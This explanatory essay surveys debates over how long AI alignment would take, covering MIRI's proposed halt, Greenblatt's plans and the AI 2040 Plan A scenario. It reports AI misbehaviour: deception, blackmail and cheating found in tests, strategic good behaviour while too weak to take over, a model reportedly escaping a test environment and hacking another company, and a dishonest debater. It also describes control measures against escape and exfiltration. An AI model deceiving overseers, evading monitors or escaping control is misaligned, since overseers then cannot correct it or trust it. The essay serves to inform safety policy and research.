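# How Long Solving AI Alignment Might Take, and Whether It Can Be Done in a Race

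## What it would mean to solve alignment, and how much time there may be

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. Researchers disagree most about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Several companies are in a race to build such systems, in which each gains by building a stronger system before the others. People disagree about how long the alignment research would take and how long there is before superintelligence arrives. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "solved" for different achievements and give dates for different events.

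The basic difficulty is that developers train AI systems by reward, and a system can earn the reward without learning what they intended. Suppose a programmer wants a strong Go program and rewards it for beating one opponent of fixed, modest strength. The program soon finds moves that work only against weak play, and then loses badly to a strong player. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who now leads research at a nonprofit called Resolution, described this effect to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. He is an amateur Go player, and he gets worse at the game himself if he faces too many weak opponents. Any system that optimises long enough against an imperfect measure will score well on it while doing badly at what it was meant to measure. By the same logic, people who grade the work of a system far more capable than they are will be like the weak opponent.

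*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer. "Knowing" is meant very broadly and covers biases that the system picked up in training. An AI is misaligned, for example, if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and words it to survive human scrutiny. An AI that burns out a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance has made a mistake, but is not misaligned.

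### Three things people call "solved"

The most modest claim, that today's models behave acceptably, has a fair case behind it but needs qualifying. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects the evidence. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether a machine could ever learn human values. Since then, training on vast amounts of human text has given models a working grasp of them. Progress has also come in small steps, so developers could correct their mistakes from one model to the next. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the same article reports that researchers who set out to provoke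 bad behaviour in models have found blackmail, deception and cheating.

A stronger claim is that a method exists which should work on systems smarter than people. Good behaviour today is only weak evidence for this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people can still check current models by reading what they did, because the transcripts may be long but contain nothing beyond human understanding. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" for this reason.

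Irving worries about how a system will behave outside the conditions it was trained in. Around 2022 he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism in its factual answers, but it would readily write horrible racist poems. Irving partly accepts the objection that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones generalise better, but he thinks developers are relying on this more than they should.

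The companies do have a candidate method, which Irving says combines training a model to have a good character, close monitoring, and "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems as they get stronger. One form is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued over physics problems that the judge had not seen. One way the dishonest debater could win was to make a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could answer that a real flaw would be easy to point to. Irving says that there is still no good solution, and that the same problem threatens every form of scalable oversight once AI systems become too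 capable for people to check reliably.

The strongest claim is that developers have good reason to be confident that the method works. Engineers express such confidence in a safety case, which Shah and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A method could succeed without anyone being able to make that argument beforehand. Irving thinks this may be roughly the companies' situation, in that their mixture of techniques could work but nobody has a strong argument that it will. Having the argument beforehand matters because a serious enough failure in a superintelligent system might be irreversible, leaving developers no chance to try again.

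Google DeepMind's plan shows how the time available affects which of these goals a developer pursues. Shah and colleagues say some approaches might offer more general theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready in time. Since they thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, they chose methods that developers can apply quickly to existing systems. They also limited the plan to AI that matches roughly the top one per cent of skilled adults, and left the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

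An estimate in years therefore means little without a definition of "solved." Someone who says alignment is nearly done, meaning that current models behave well, does not contradict someone who says it will take thirty years to be sure that a superintelligent model will behave well. Leike also cautions that even if alignment is solvable, someone still has to do the work, and developers have to use the results.

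### Putting the difficulty in years

One way to make the estimates comparable is to fix the level of confidence in advance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI of about human level across most intellectual work. The difficulty of alignment can then take the form of a ratio:

*years humanity would need to build aligned AGI if it built no AGI until it was more than 95% confident of its safety ÷ years humanity will need to build AGI in the world as it is*

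A ratio of 1 means that caution adds no time. Suppose the careful route takes twelve years. If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, the ratio is 1.2 and the world has to delay it by two years. If AGI would otherwise arrive in three, the ratio is 4 and the delay is nine years. The research is equally hard in both cases, so any estimate of the ratio or the delay depends on a forecast of AI progress.

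The choice of 95% also matters. Dalrymple's 5–8% would already nearly meet that standard, at least if extinction is the only harm that counts. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, an AI professor who does believe safe AI is possible, says companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the levels of risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors. By his standard, the numerator of the ratio could be many times larger.

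An estimate in calendar years also leaves out how many people are working. A person-year is one person working full-time for a year, so a hundred person-years could be fifty researchers working for two years or a hundred working for one. Hiring more people shortens a project only where the work can be divided. Serial time is the part that extra people can't shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before. In her debate experiments, Barnes found a flaw in the rules, fixed it, ran the debates again and found another, until she reached one that nobody could fix. A second team could hardly have started on the later flaws before somebody had dealt with the earlier ones. People disagree about how much of the remaining research is serial.

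In a race, the time a developer can spend on being careful is limited to its lead over its nearest rival. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a gap of about seven months between Chinese models and the best American ones, and the leading American companies may be closer to each other than that. The lead has to cover the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money or lost capability involved in making a system aligned. Irving thinks the training methods that work for alignment may turn out slower than those that don't, and he mentions a factor of two to ten. At a factor of two, a one-year project would take an extra year, which is longer than a seven-month lead. Any time beyond the lead has to come from an agreement among the competitors, either on a slowdown, in which capabilities grow less quickly than they could, or on a pause, in which they stop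 growing for a while.

### How much time there may be

The central dates in forecasts made during 2026 range from 2027 to 2038. Irving agreed with his interviewer that his most likely case is full superintelligence within two to three years of June 2026. He reasons that AI is already very good at tasks with checkable answers, and that its skill at fuzzier work, such as planning and intuition, lags by less than people assume. The interviewer's summary (Reed, 2026) adds that Irving readily allows that it could take ten to twenty years, and hopes it will.

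The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly forecast an earlier milestone, the arrival of an "automated coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Both moved their dates slightly earlier again in August.

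In the simplest version of the August method, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The forecasters suspect that employees overrate the help they get, so the estimate depends heavily on how far to believe them.

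In November the dates moved much further, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had spent eleven weeks inside the company. They estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar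 work would arrive before 2028. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to a Japanese article on his call for a pause (HeadTopics, 2026).

There are good reasons to treat these November figures as tentative. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The newsletter writer TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the dates moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Lifland's own median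 for that milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of a single report, so new evidence could move it back.

Some people expect such AI later. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for "transformative" AI, which could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science, but he could not rule it out within nine months. He warned against using that uncertainty to pick the most convenient date, and said governments should both hedge against early AI and start on treaties and technical work that may need many years.

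These forecasts differ partly because they are of different things. An AI could replace software engineers in 2028 and still be a mediocre lawyer in 2040. But the different definitions don't explain the whole gap. Full superintelligence would count as transformative by Ord's description, yet Irving's most likely date for it is about nine years before Ord's median for transformative AI.

They also disagree about which event ends the time available for alignment. Ord treats the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline, and his median forecast puts that about twelve years away. Lifland and colleagues would set the deadline earlier, at the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, because a company that used a misaligned one to build its successors would already be in a very bad position. Using AI this way is a form of handoff, in which people let AI systems take over the research and decisions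 that produce the next systems. Lifland and colleagues forecast that this step could come within about a year.

There are three positions on how to respond to this uncertainty about time. Some researchers, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky, think alignment needs decades of work and that the development of stronger systems must halt until it is done. Others think a slowdown of some years, spent on safety research, would be enough. The most optimistic think that alignment can keep pace with capabilities, or that a delay would be worth its drawbacks only if it were short.

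## The view that it would take decades and cannot be done in a race

The best-known case for halting AI development comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their claim is mainly about retries, though people often take them to be saying that alignment needs some large number of years. On the book's website, in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), they write that humanity would probably solve the problem in a hundred years if it could retry as often as it liked. They think researchers would very likely settle on a wrong answer, even with three hundred years, if they had no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

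### Why more time might not be enough

In their view, sciences usually reach the truth by being wrong first. Researchers hold on to a theory for too long, until the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. Alignment researchers would presumably do the same. They might develop a theory of how an AI's goals change as it gets smarter that fits every system they have tested. The evidence that could refute it would come from a much smarter system. But if the theory were wrong, that system might kill everyone, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

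Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the point at which a system first becomes so capable that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he wrote that getting something right on such a try is an extraordinary thing to ask of anyone in science or engineering.

The argument holds only if weaker systems can't supply the missing evidence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal for a halt, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say that much tougher alignment problems will probably appear only at capability levels where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Suppose an AI would take control if it could be sure of succeeding. While it is too weak to succeed, it has good reason to behave well, and people studying it would see only the good behaviour.

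Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that researchers could tell whether they had succeeded. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on the book's website, they compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to turning lead into gold. The alchemists couldn't distinguish knowing how to do it from merely thinking they knew, though the two should feel different. If alignment researchers are in the same position, a company's confidence in its method is weak evidence that the method works.

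A race makes this worse because it leaves no time to look for mistakes. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but other countries didn't, the gain would probably be a couple of years. Soares has also argued that much of the research has to be done in sequence, so hiring more people can't replace the time it takes.

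### How far the astronomy example goes

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with the history of astronomy. By 500 CE, they write, astronomers had agreed that the Sun goes around the Earth. When Copernicus later proposed the opposite, most astronomers rejected it. Then Galileo built a telescope and saw moons circling Jupiter, which pushed the scientific community towards the right answer.

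Jupiter's moons showed that some bodies don't circle the Earth, but they didn't show that the Earth moves. They were also compatible with Tycho Brahe's earlier system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Johannes Kepler got very close to the truth without a telescope. He worked out from naked-eye observations that Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse, and published this in 1609, the year before Galileo announced the moons.

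Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people sometimes work out a correct theory before it can be tested. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. But they think such people are too rare to rely on. Kepler's case supports them, because most astronomers were slow to follow him. One person having the right theory of alignment would not be enough if the people building the system believed a different one.

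The example is less helpful for judging the consequences of error. Believing that the Sun went around the Earth did astronomers very little harm, and they could go on believing it for well over a thousand years. People whose mistakes kill tend to check their work more carefully. Yudkowsky complained in TIME that AI developers don't. He wrote that the field would be shut down the next day if it had to meet even the standards for a bridge carrying a couple of thousand cars.

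A new bridge usually stands up the first time because its engineers can draw on a long record of failures that other people survived. They know how strong steel is because others have tested it until it broke, and they have learned from earlier bridges that fell down. Whether alignment researchers can have such a record depends on how much they can learn about strong systems from the failures of weak ones, which is disputed.

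Astronomers could also get their new evidence from the telescope without risking anything. The equivalent for alignment would be a way to look inside an AI and see what it would do if it were far more capable. Scher and colleagues say that researchers can sometimes find the parts of a model that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, but that most of its workings remain opaque. If that changed, researchers might be able to correct a false theory before the first critical try.

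Astronomy shows that experts can agree on something false for a very long time, but a single example, picked because the experts were wrong, can't establish that they very likely would in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares also give no calculation behind the hundred years or the three hundred, so it is best to treat both figures as illustrations.

### What the halt would stop

MIRI published its proposed agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times that many. Developers could give existing models up to 10²³ operations of further training. Any run above 10²² would need approval from American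 and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow tools for uses such as medical diagnosis.

Governments would enforce the limits by tracking the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would reach the 10²² mark in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned amount.

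The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would fit under the ceiling in a little over two years. Hardware limits alone could not hold for decades, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

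A country could leave with twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it couldn't build superintelligence. If a government or company tried to build it anyway, members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, and they suggest working up to it in stages.

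### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues propose a halt with no end date, lasting "potentially decades". They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want governments to prepare for a long halt that they could shorten if the extra time proved unnecessary.

They also list some conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions. There should be a strong alignment field that has been solving related problems for years, and an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. The world should have strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Governments might add conditions on other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

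The condition about consensus is hard to reconcile with the argument from astronomy. If researchers who can't test their theory on a superintelligence will very likely agree on the wrong answer, their agreement is a poor reason to let anyone build one. The track record has a similar weakness, because it would come from systems too weak to be dangerous. A halt would give researchers time to find some of their mistakes, but by MIRI's reasoning they would still be likely to fail on the first critical try.

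In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the best plan they can think of is to buy time for biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, so that alignment researchers could be one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such researchers might notice when they were rationalising, and their plans might actually work when they expected them to. Unlike an AI, they would also start with ordinary human motives.

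*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists possible methods, including embryo selection, gene editing in adults and devices that connect brains to computers. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology and that success isn't guaranteed. If the method worked only on embryos, the halt might take decades, because the researchers would have to be born, grow up and learn the subject before they could begin. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the research itself to take years or decades more. They say that even enhanced researchers could not beat the AI industry in a six-year race, so the companies would have to stop first.

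*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification) argues briefly that enhancement would reduce the risk of extinction. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce it, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best possible, so raising intelligence would probably help. This is a reasonable argument for some benefit, but it doesn't show that smarter researchers would stop agreeing on false theories. Isaac Newton was about as intelligent as anyone has been, and he spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares are relying on people smarter than Newton to be different, and there are no such people to study.

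This uncertainty makes the length of the halt hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want it to be permanent, and they think a permanent ban would probably require draconian control over what people think and do. But if enhancement failed and nothing replaced it, governments might never have good reason to lift the restrictions. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a 10–50% chance that society will delay advanced AI by more than ten years under laws with no fixed expiry date.

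The halt could also end too early. Scher and colleagues worry about secret projects, and say world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that such a project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Whether a halt would waste the years

Some researchers who want AI development to slow down still object to stopping it. They say alignment researchers need more capable systems to experiment on, as well as time, because those systems are closer to the ones people worry about. More capable systems may also be able to help with the research. If capabilities stopped advancing, researchers could spend decades studying the wrong kind of system.

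The details of the agreement give this objection some support. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list. Many alignment methods are ways of training a model, so a researcher who invented one might need an international body's approval before trying it at that scale.

MIRI's partial reply is that researchers could keep studying today's models, smaller training runs would need no permission, and the international body could authorise special runs for narrow safety purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that experiments are themselves risky, because they expect people studying language models to learn enough to build much more efficient AIs long before they learn enough to align them. As for getting help from more capable systems, they think an AI able to solve the hardest parts of alignment would already be dangerous.

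This reply is convincing for the early years of a halt, because researchers still understand little about the models they have, but it is less convincing for the thirtieth year. By then, the case for waiting would depend on no system being both strong enough to teach researchers something new and weak enough to contain. Scher and colleagues say nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. That is a good reason to stop early, but it also means they can't rule out a useful system somewhat above their ceiling.

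### Whether current models count against the argument

Another objection is that alignment has gone better than this school expected. Today's models have a working grasp of human values and mostly follow instructions. If Yudkowsky's way of thinking made these models look harder to align than they were, people have less reason to trust what it implies about superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues reply that developers still haven't solved much easier problems. Users can "jailbreak" the best models by wording a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. The jailbreaks are weaker evidence than the lying, since they often involve a person tricking a model that would otherwise behave as intended. But both show that training does not reliably produce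 the behaviour developers want.

In this reply, MIRI does treat good and bad results differently. It counts misbehaviour in current models as evidence that the methods are poor, but responds to good behaviour by saying the hard problems haven't appeared yet. This is partly justified, because a bridge that sags under a car will not carry a lorry, but one that carries the car still might not. But if good behaviour in weaker systems were no evidence at all, no result could weaken the case for a halt until it was too late to matter. Scher and colleagues don't go that far, because one of their conditions for lifting the halt is a record of success on alignment problems, which researchers would have to build on weaker systems.

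## The view that a slowdown of years would be enough

Some researchers agree with MIRI that the current race is extremely dangerous, but think that a few years to a decade of deliberate safety work would remove most of the danger. Many of them would let AI keep improving during that time, but more slowly, because they want better AI systems to help with the research.

### Greenblatt's five plans

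Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put numbers on this view in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He sorted five plans, A through E, by the political will each needs and the time it would allow for safety work, and he estimated the risk that AI systems would take over.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk |
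|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | One to three years | Between A and E |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Almost none | Between A and E |
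| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

The percentages are Greenblatt's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. The fall from 75% to 7% also can't be due to time alone, because under Plan A governments take the danger seriously, invest heavily in safety and keep the growth of capabilities under control. A company that had ten years but no interest in safety could waste all of them.

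Greenblatt nevertheless advised people to work mainly on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Those plans are far from safe. He and a colleague later wrote a roadmap for a careful company with a lead of one to twelve months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they thought a takeover by misaligned AI was arguably the roadmap's most likely outcome.

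### A deal between the United States and China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed version of the ten-year option. It is a year-by-year scenario by six authors, including Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American government makes consistently good decisions while other countries act in their own interests.

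Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, at its simplest, as an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, so that each could take the time it needed without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

Neither country trusts the other, so the scenario's deal is meant to be safe to join even if the other side tries to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control where new chips go. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records. Most of these chips are in enormous data centres that would be hard to hide, and the scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the total. The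 two countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each could monitor the other's work. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training and selling models in these data centres. The two governments would set a ceiling on how capable the models could be and raise it at the same time. Developers would also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that they should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work.

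The ceiling would rise quickly in the early 2030s and then stop in the middle of the decade, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts. Even with the slowdown, in the scenario described by 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

### How alignment research would fill the decade

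The authors don't assume that these expert-level AIs would be aligned. They rely mainly on control, which means arranging things so that an AI can't do serious harm even if it tries to. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would watch each model and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

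Security teams would keep testing these defences, sometimes with AIs told to act as if they were misaligned. Developers would make sure people could still read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. They would also create a few model organisms (AIs deliberately trained to have a fault) to see what a misaligned system would try. If an AI escaped, people would be prepared to bargain with it. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why nobody in the scenario builds one at this stage.

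The second job would be to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do alignment research. A misaligned AI might sabotage the research, or produce work that only looked good. Researchers would therefore first get what help they could from the AIs under close supervision, and use it to make them more honest. This would involve better training data, redesigned training methods and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The aim would be an AI that really was honest and cooperative, even if nobody could guarantee that it would stay so in every situation.

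Once the AIs reached that standard, developers would put vast numbers of them to work on alignment, for what Alexander describes as tens of billions of researcher-years. Ideally the AIs would replace today's poorly understood models with a more mathematical kind of system, and prove that it was aligned or at least that it would let people correct it. Meanwhile, people would debate which values to give it.

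In about 2040, once people were very certain that the AIs were aligned, governments would give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear missiles. Elected and other human leaders would still make ordinary policy. Building superintelligence would require a further standard of proof. The AIs in the scenario reach that standard soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving. If the AIs said they needed until 2100, he would give them that long. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

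One gap is that the AIs would have to answer philosophical questions whose answers nobody can easily check. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a team member agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default. He wished the team had thought about it more carefully. He hoped people would make progress on it because so many would have spent years working with roughly human-level AIs.

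### What the ten years rest on

Kokotajlo is much more confident that a few months would be too short than that ten years would be long enough. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, asked why developers couldn't fix problems as they came up. Her example was a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that developers can only fix the failures they can see this way, and a misaligned AI might hide its failures.

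He also expects delays to add up. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess what they have built and repeat some of the training with a different design. Four such delays of six months each would add two years. The alignment tax may also include longer training, which would add more time.

These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they don't show that it would be about ten years. Kokotajlo said he was "not even sure a decade would be enough", and that it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers could finish the work in a few years if they were as good as people, thought a hundred times faster and were already aligned.

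On those figures, the AIs would do a hundred billion researcher-years of thinking in each calendar year. But the calculation assumes people have already built a billion AI researchers they can trust, which is one of the hardest parts of the plan. It also largely leaves out work that has to wait for an experiment to finish.

In the scenario, this workforce also has less than a decade. Alexander writes of spending about ten years with expert-level AI, but the pause begins in the mid-2030s and the handover comes in about 2040, which leaves roughly five years. The authors' ten years include the time needed to develop those AIs safely.

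The figure is based partly on how long they think a deal could last. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades. A secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might also catch up eventually, though the authors calculate that this would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until somebody could train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. Alexander adds that the world would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. He concludes that governments should get what they want out of the deal within a decade or two.

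The authors have an argument, supported by some modelling, for why a slowdown shouldn't last much longer than this, but their belief that alignment researchers could finish in that time is a judgement. Nobody has arrived at ten years by listing the remaining problems and estimating how long each would take.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the plan makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need it but easy enough to finish before the deal collapses. A ten-year slowdown would be mostly unnecessary if the research needed one year, and the deal would probably collapse too early if the research needed fifty.

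The authors don't seem strongly attached to ten years. They also describe a Plan S, for "shutdown", which would aim to gain more than 25 years. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Someone who had worked on the project suggested limiting the supply of chips much more severely and letting algorithms improve, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. One author considered this one of about five plans that could compete with theirs.

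Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted Plan A. This is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Greenblatt estimated only the risk of an AI takeover, and did so nine months before the scenario came out.

### Irving's case for slowing now

Geoffrey Irving wants governments to slow AI down, though he doesn't claim to know how many years alignment needs. His reason is that all the evidence for the companies' methods comes from weaker models. Reed asked him when governments should step in, and he said now, or preferably some time in the past.

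Irving described three levels of action. At the first, any government can work alone on defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and perhaps AI persuasion. The second is a temporary pause when a company is close to training a very dangerous model. For at least a few months, developers would move resources from capabilities to safety, and could use safer but slower training methods. At the third, several countries would agree by treaty to a longer slowdown or pause. He thinks governments should attempt all three and see how far they get.

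The second level might not be enough for the slowest of these methods. If they made training take ten times as long, as Irving thinks possible, a three-month training run would last two and a half years. A pause of a few months would be too short for that, so a company would need either a very large lead or the treaty.

Irving thinks the economic cost of stopping would be tolerable because people have barely begun to use the models they already have. He expects businesses would still be finding better uses for existing models after ten years without new ones. He admits that stronger models would do more, and more cheaply, but would accept that loss to get more time for safety. When Reed asked for evidence, Irving pointed mainly to how useful the models are for programming and to his own experience of learning to use them. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that AI frozen at its present level would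 still change the world about as much as the internet did, over some twenty years.

Irving thinks coordination may also be easier than it sounds, because fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading companies and of a few countries, could probably slow AI development if they all agreed. But a small group can still fail to agree when each member gains by going ahead. Irving says none of the company heads want to hear this argument, because they are only willing to slow down if others do too.

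Irving would also like many of the companies' safety researchers to leave and work for governments or nonprofits. The companies already have a lot of these researchers, so one more makes less difference there. This partly conflicts with Greenblatt's advice, which relies on people inside the companies to make good use of a short lead. But Irving is talking about what the next person should do, and he agrees that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

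### Whether AI would take off suddenly

Critics of AI 2040 disagree about whether its AI progress is too fast or too slow. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the scenario, thinks it predicts too sudden a leap in capabilities and too quick an effect on the economy. Others have pointed to radiologists, who still have jobs despite predictions that AI would replace them. If AI improves gradually and spreads slowly, governments will have more time to respond even without a deal.

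Mowshowitz accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. But a company could automate its own AI research before AI replaces radiologists or changes hospitals much. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed suggests that some of this is already happening, although a doubling is far short of a sudden leap.

Mitchell Porter, commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, objected from the other side. He doesn't believe that millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts could exist for years without producing superintelligence. Somebody apparently writing for the authors replied by asking who would build it, since developers could do research on legal chips only in full view of inspectors, and a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. In the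 authors' model, such a project has about a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

Porter answered that the AIs would get out of control regardless of the regulations. The reply about secret projects doesn't address this risk. The risk depends on whether the control measures would work against millions of very clever systems for several years, and nobody has yet tried them on anything comparable.

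### Whether it leaves algorithms free to improve

The deal would mostly govern what people do with large clusters of chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would keep publishing better algorithms until one was efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. He wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as they already do with some military research.

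If algorithms improved threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

Plan A would try to prevent this by steering developers towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms. Its defenders also argue that improvements in algorithms are rarely useful without a lot of computing power. A member of the team replied to the commenter that bans on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe, but he was open to stricter rules if there was political support and a way to limit the damage.

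The reply is reasonable, but a rare discovery is more likely to happen during a longer slowdown. If the chance were 3% each year (an invented figure), it would be about 26% over ten years. MIRI's agreement would reduce this risk more by restricting research directly, but it would also limit scientific freedom much more.

### Whether the deal would last

The same reply to Porter puts the chance that the deal itself fails by 2040, by dissolving or becoming much weaker, at around 50%.

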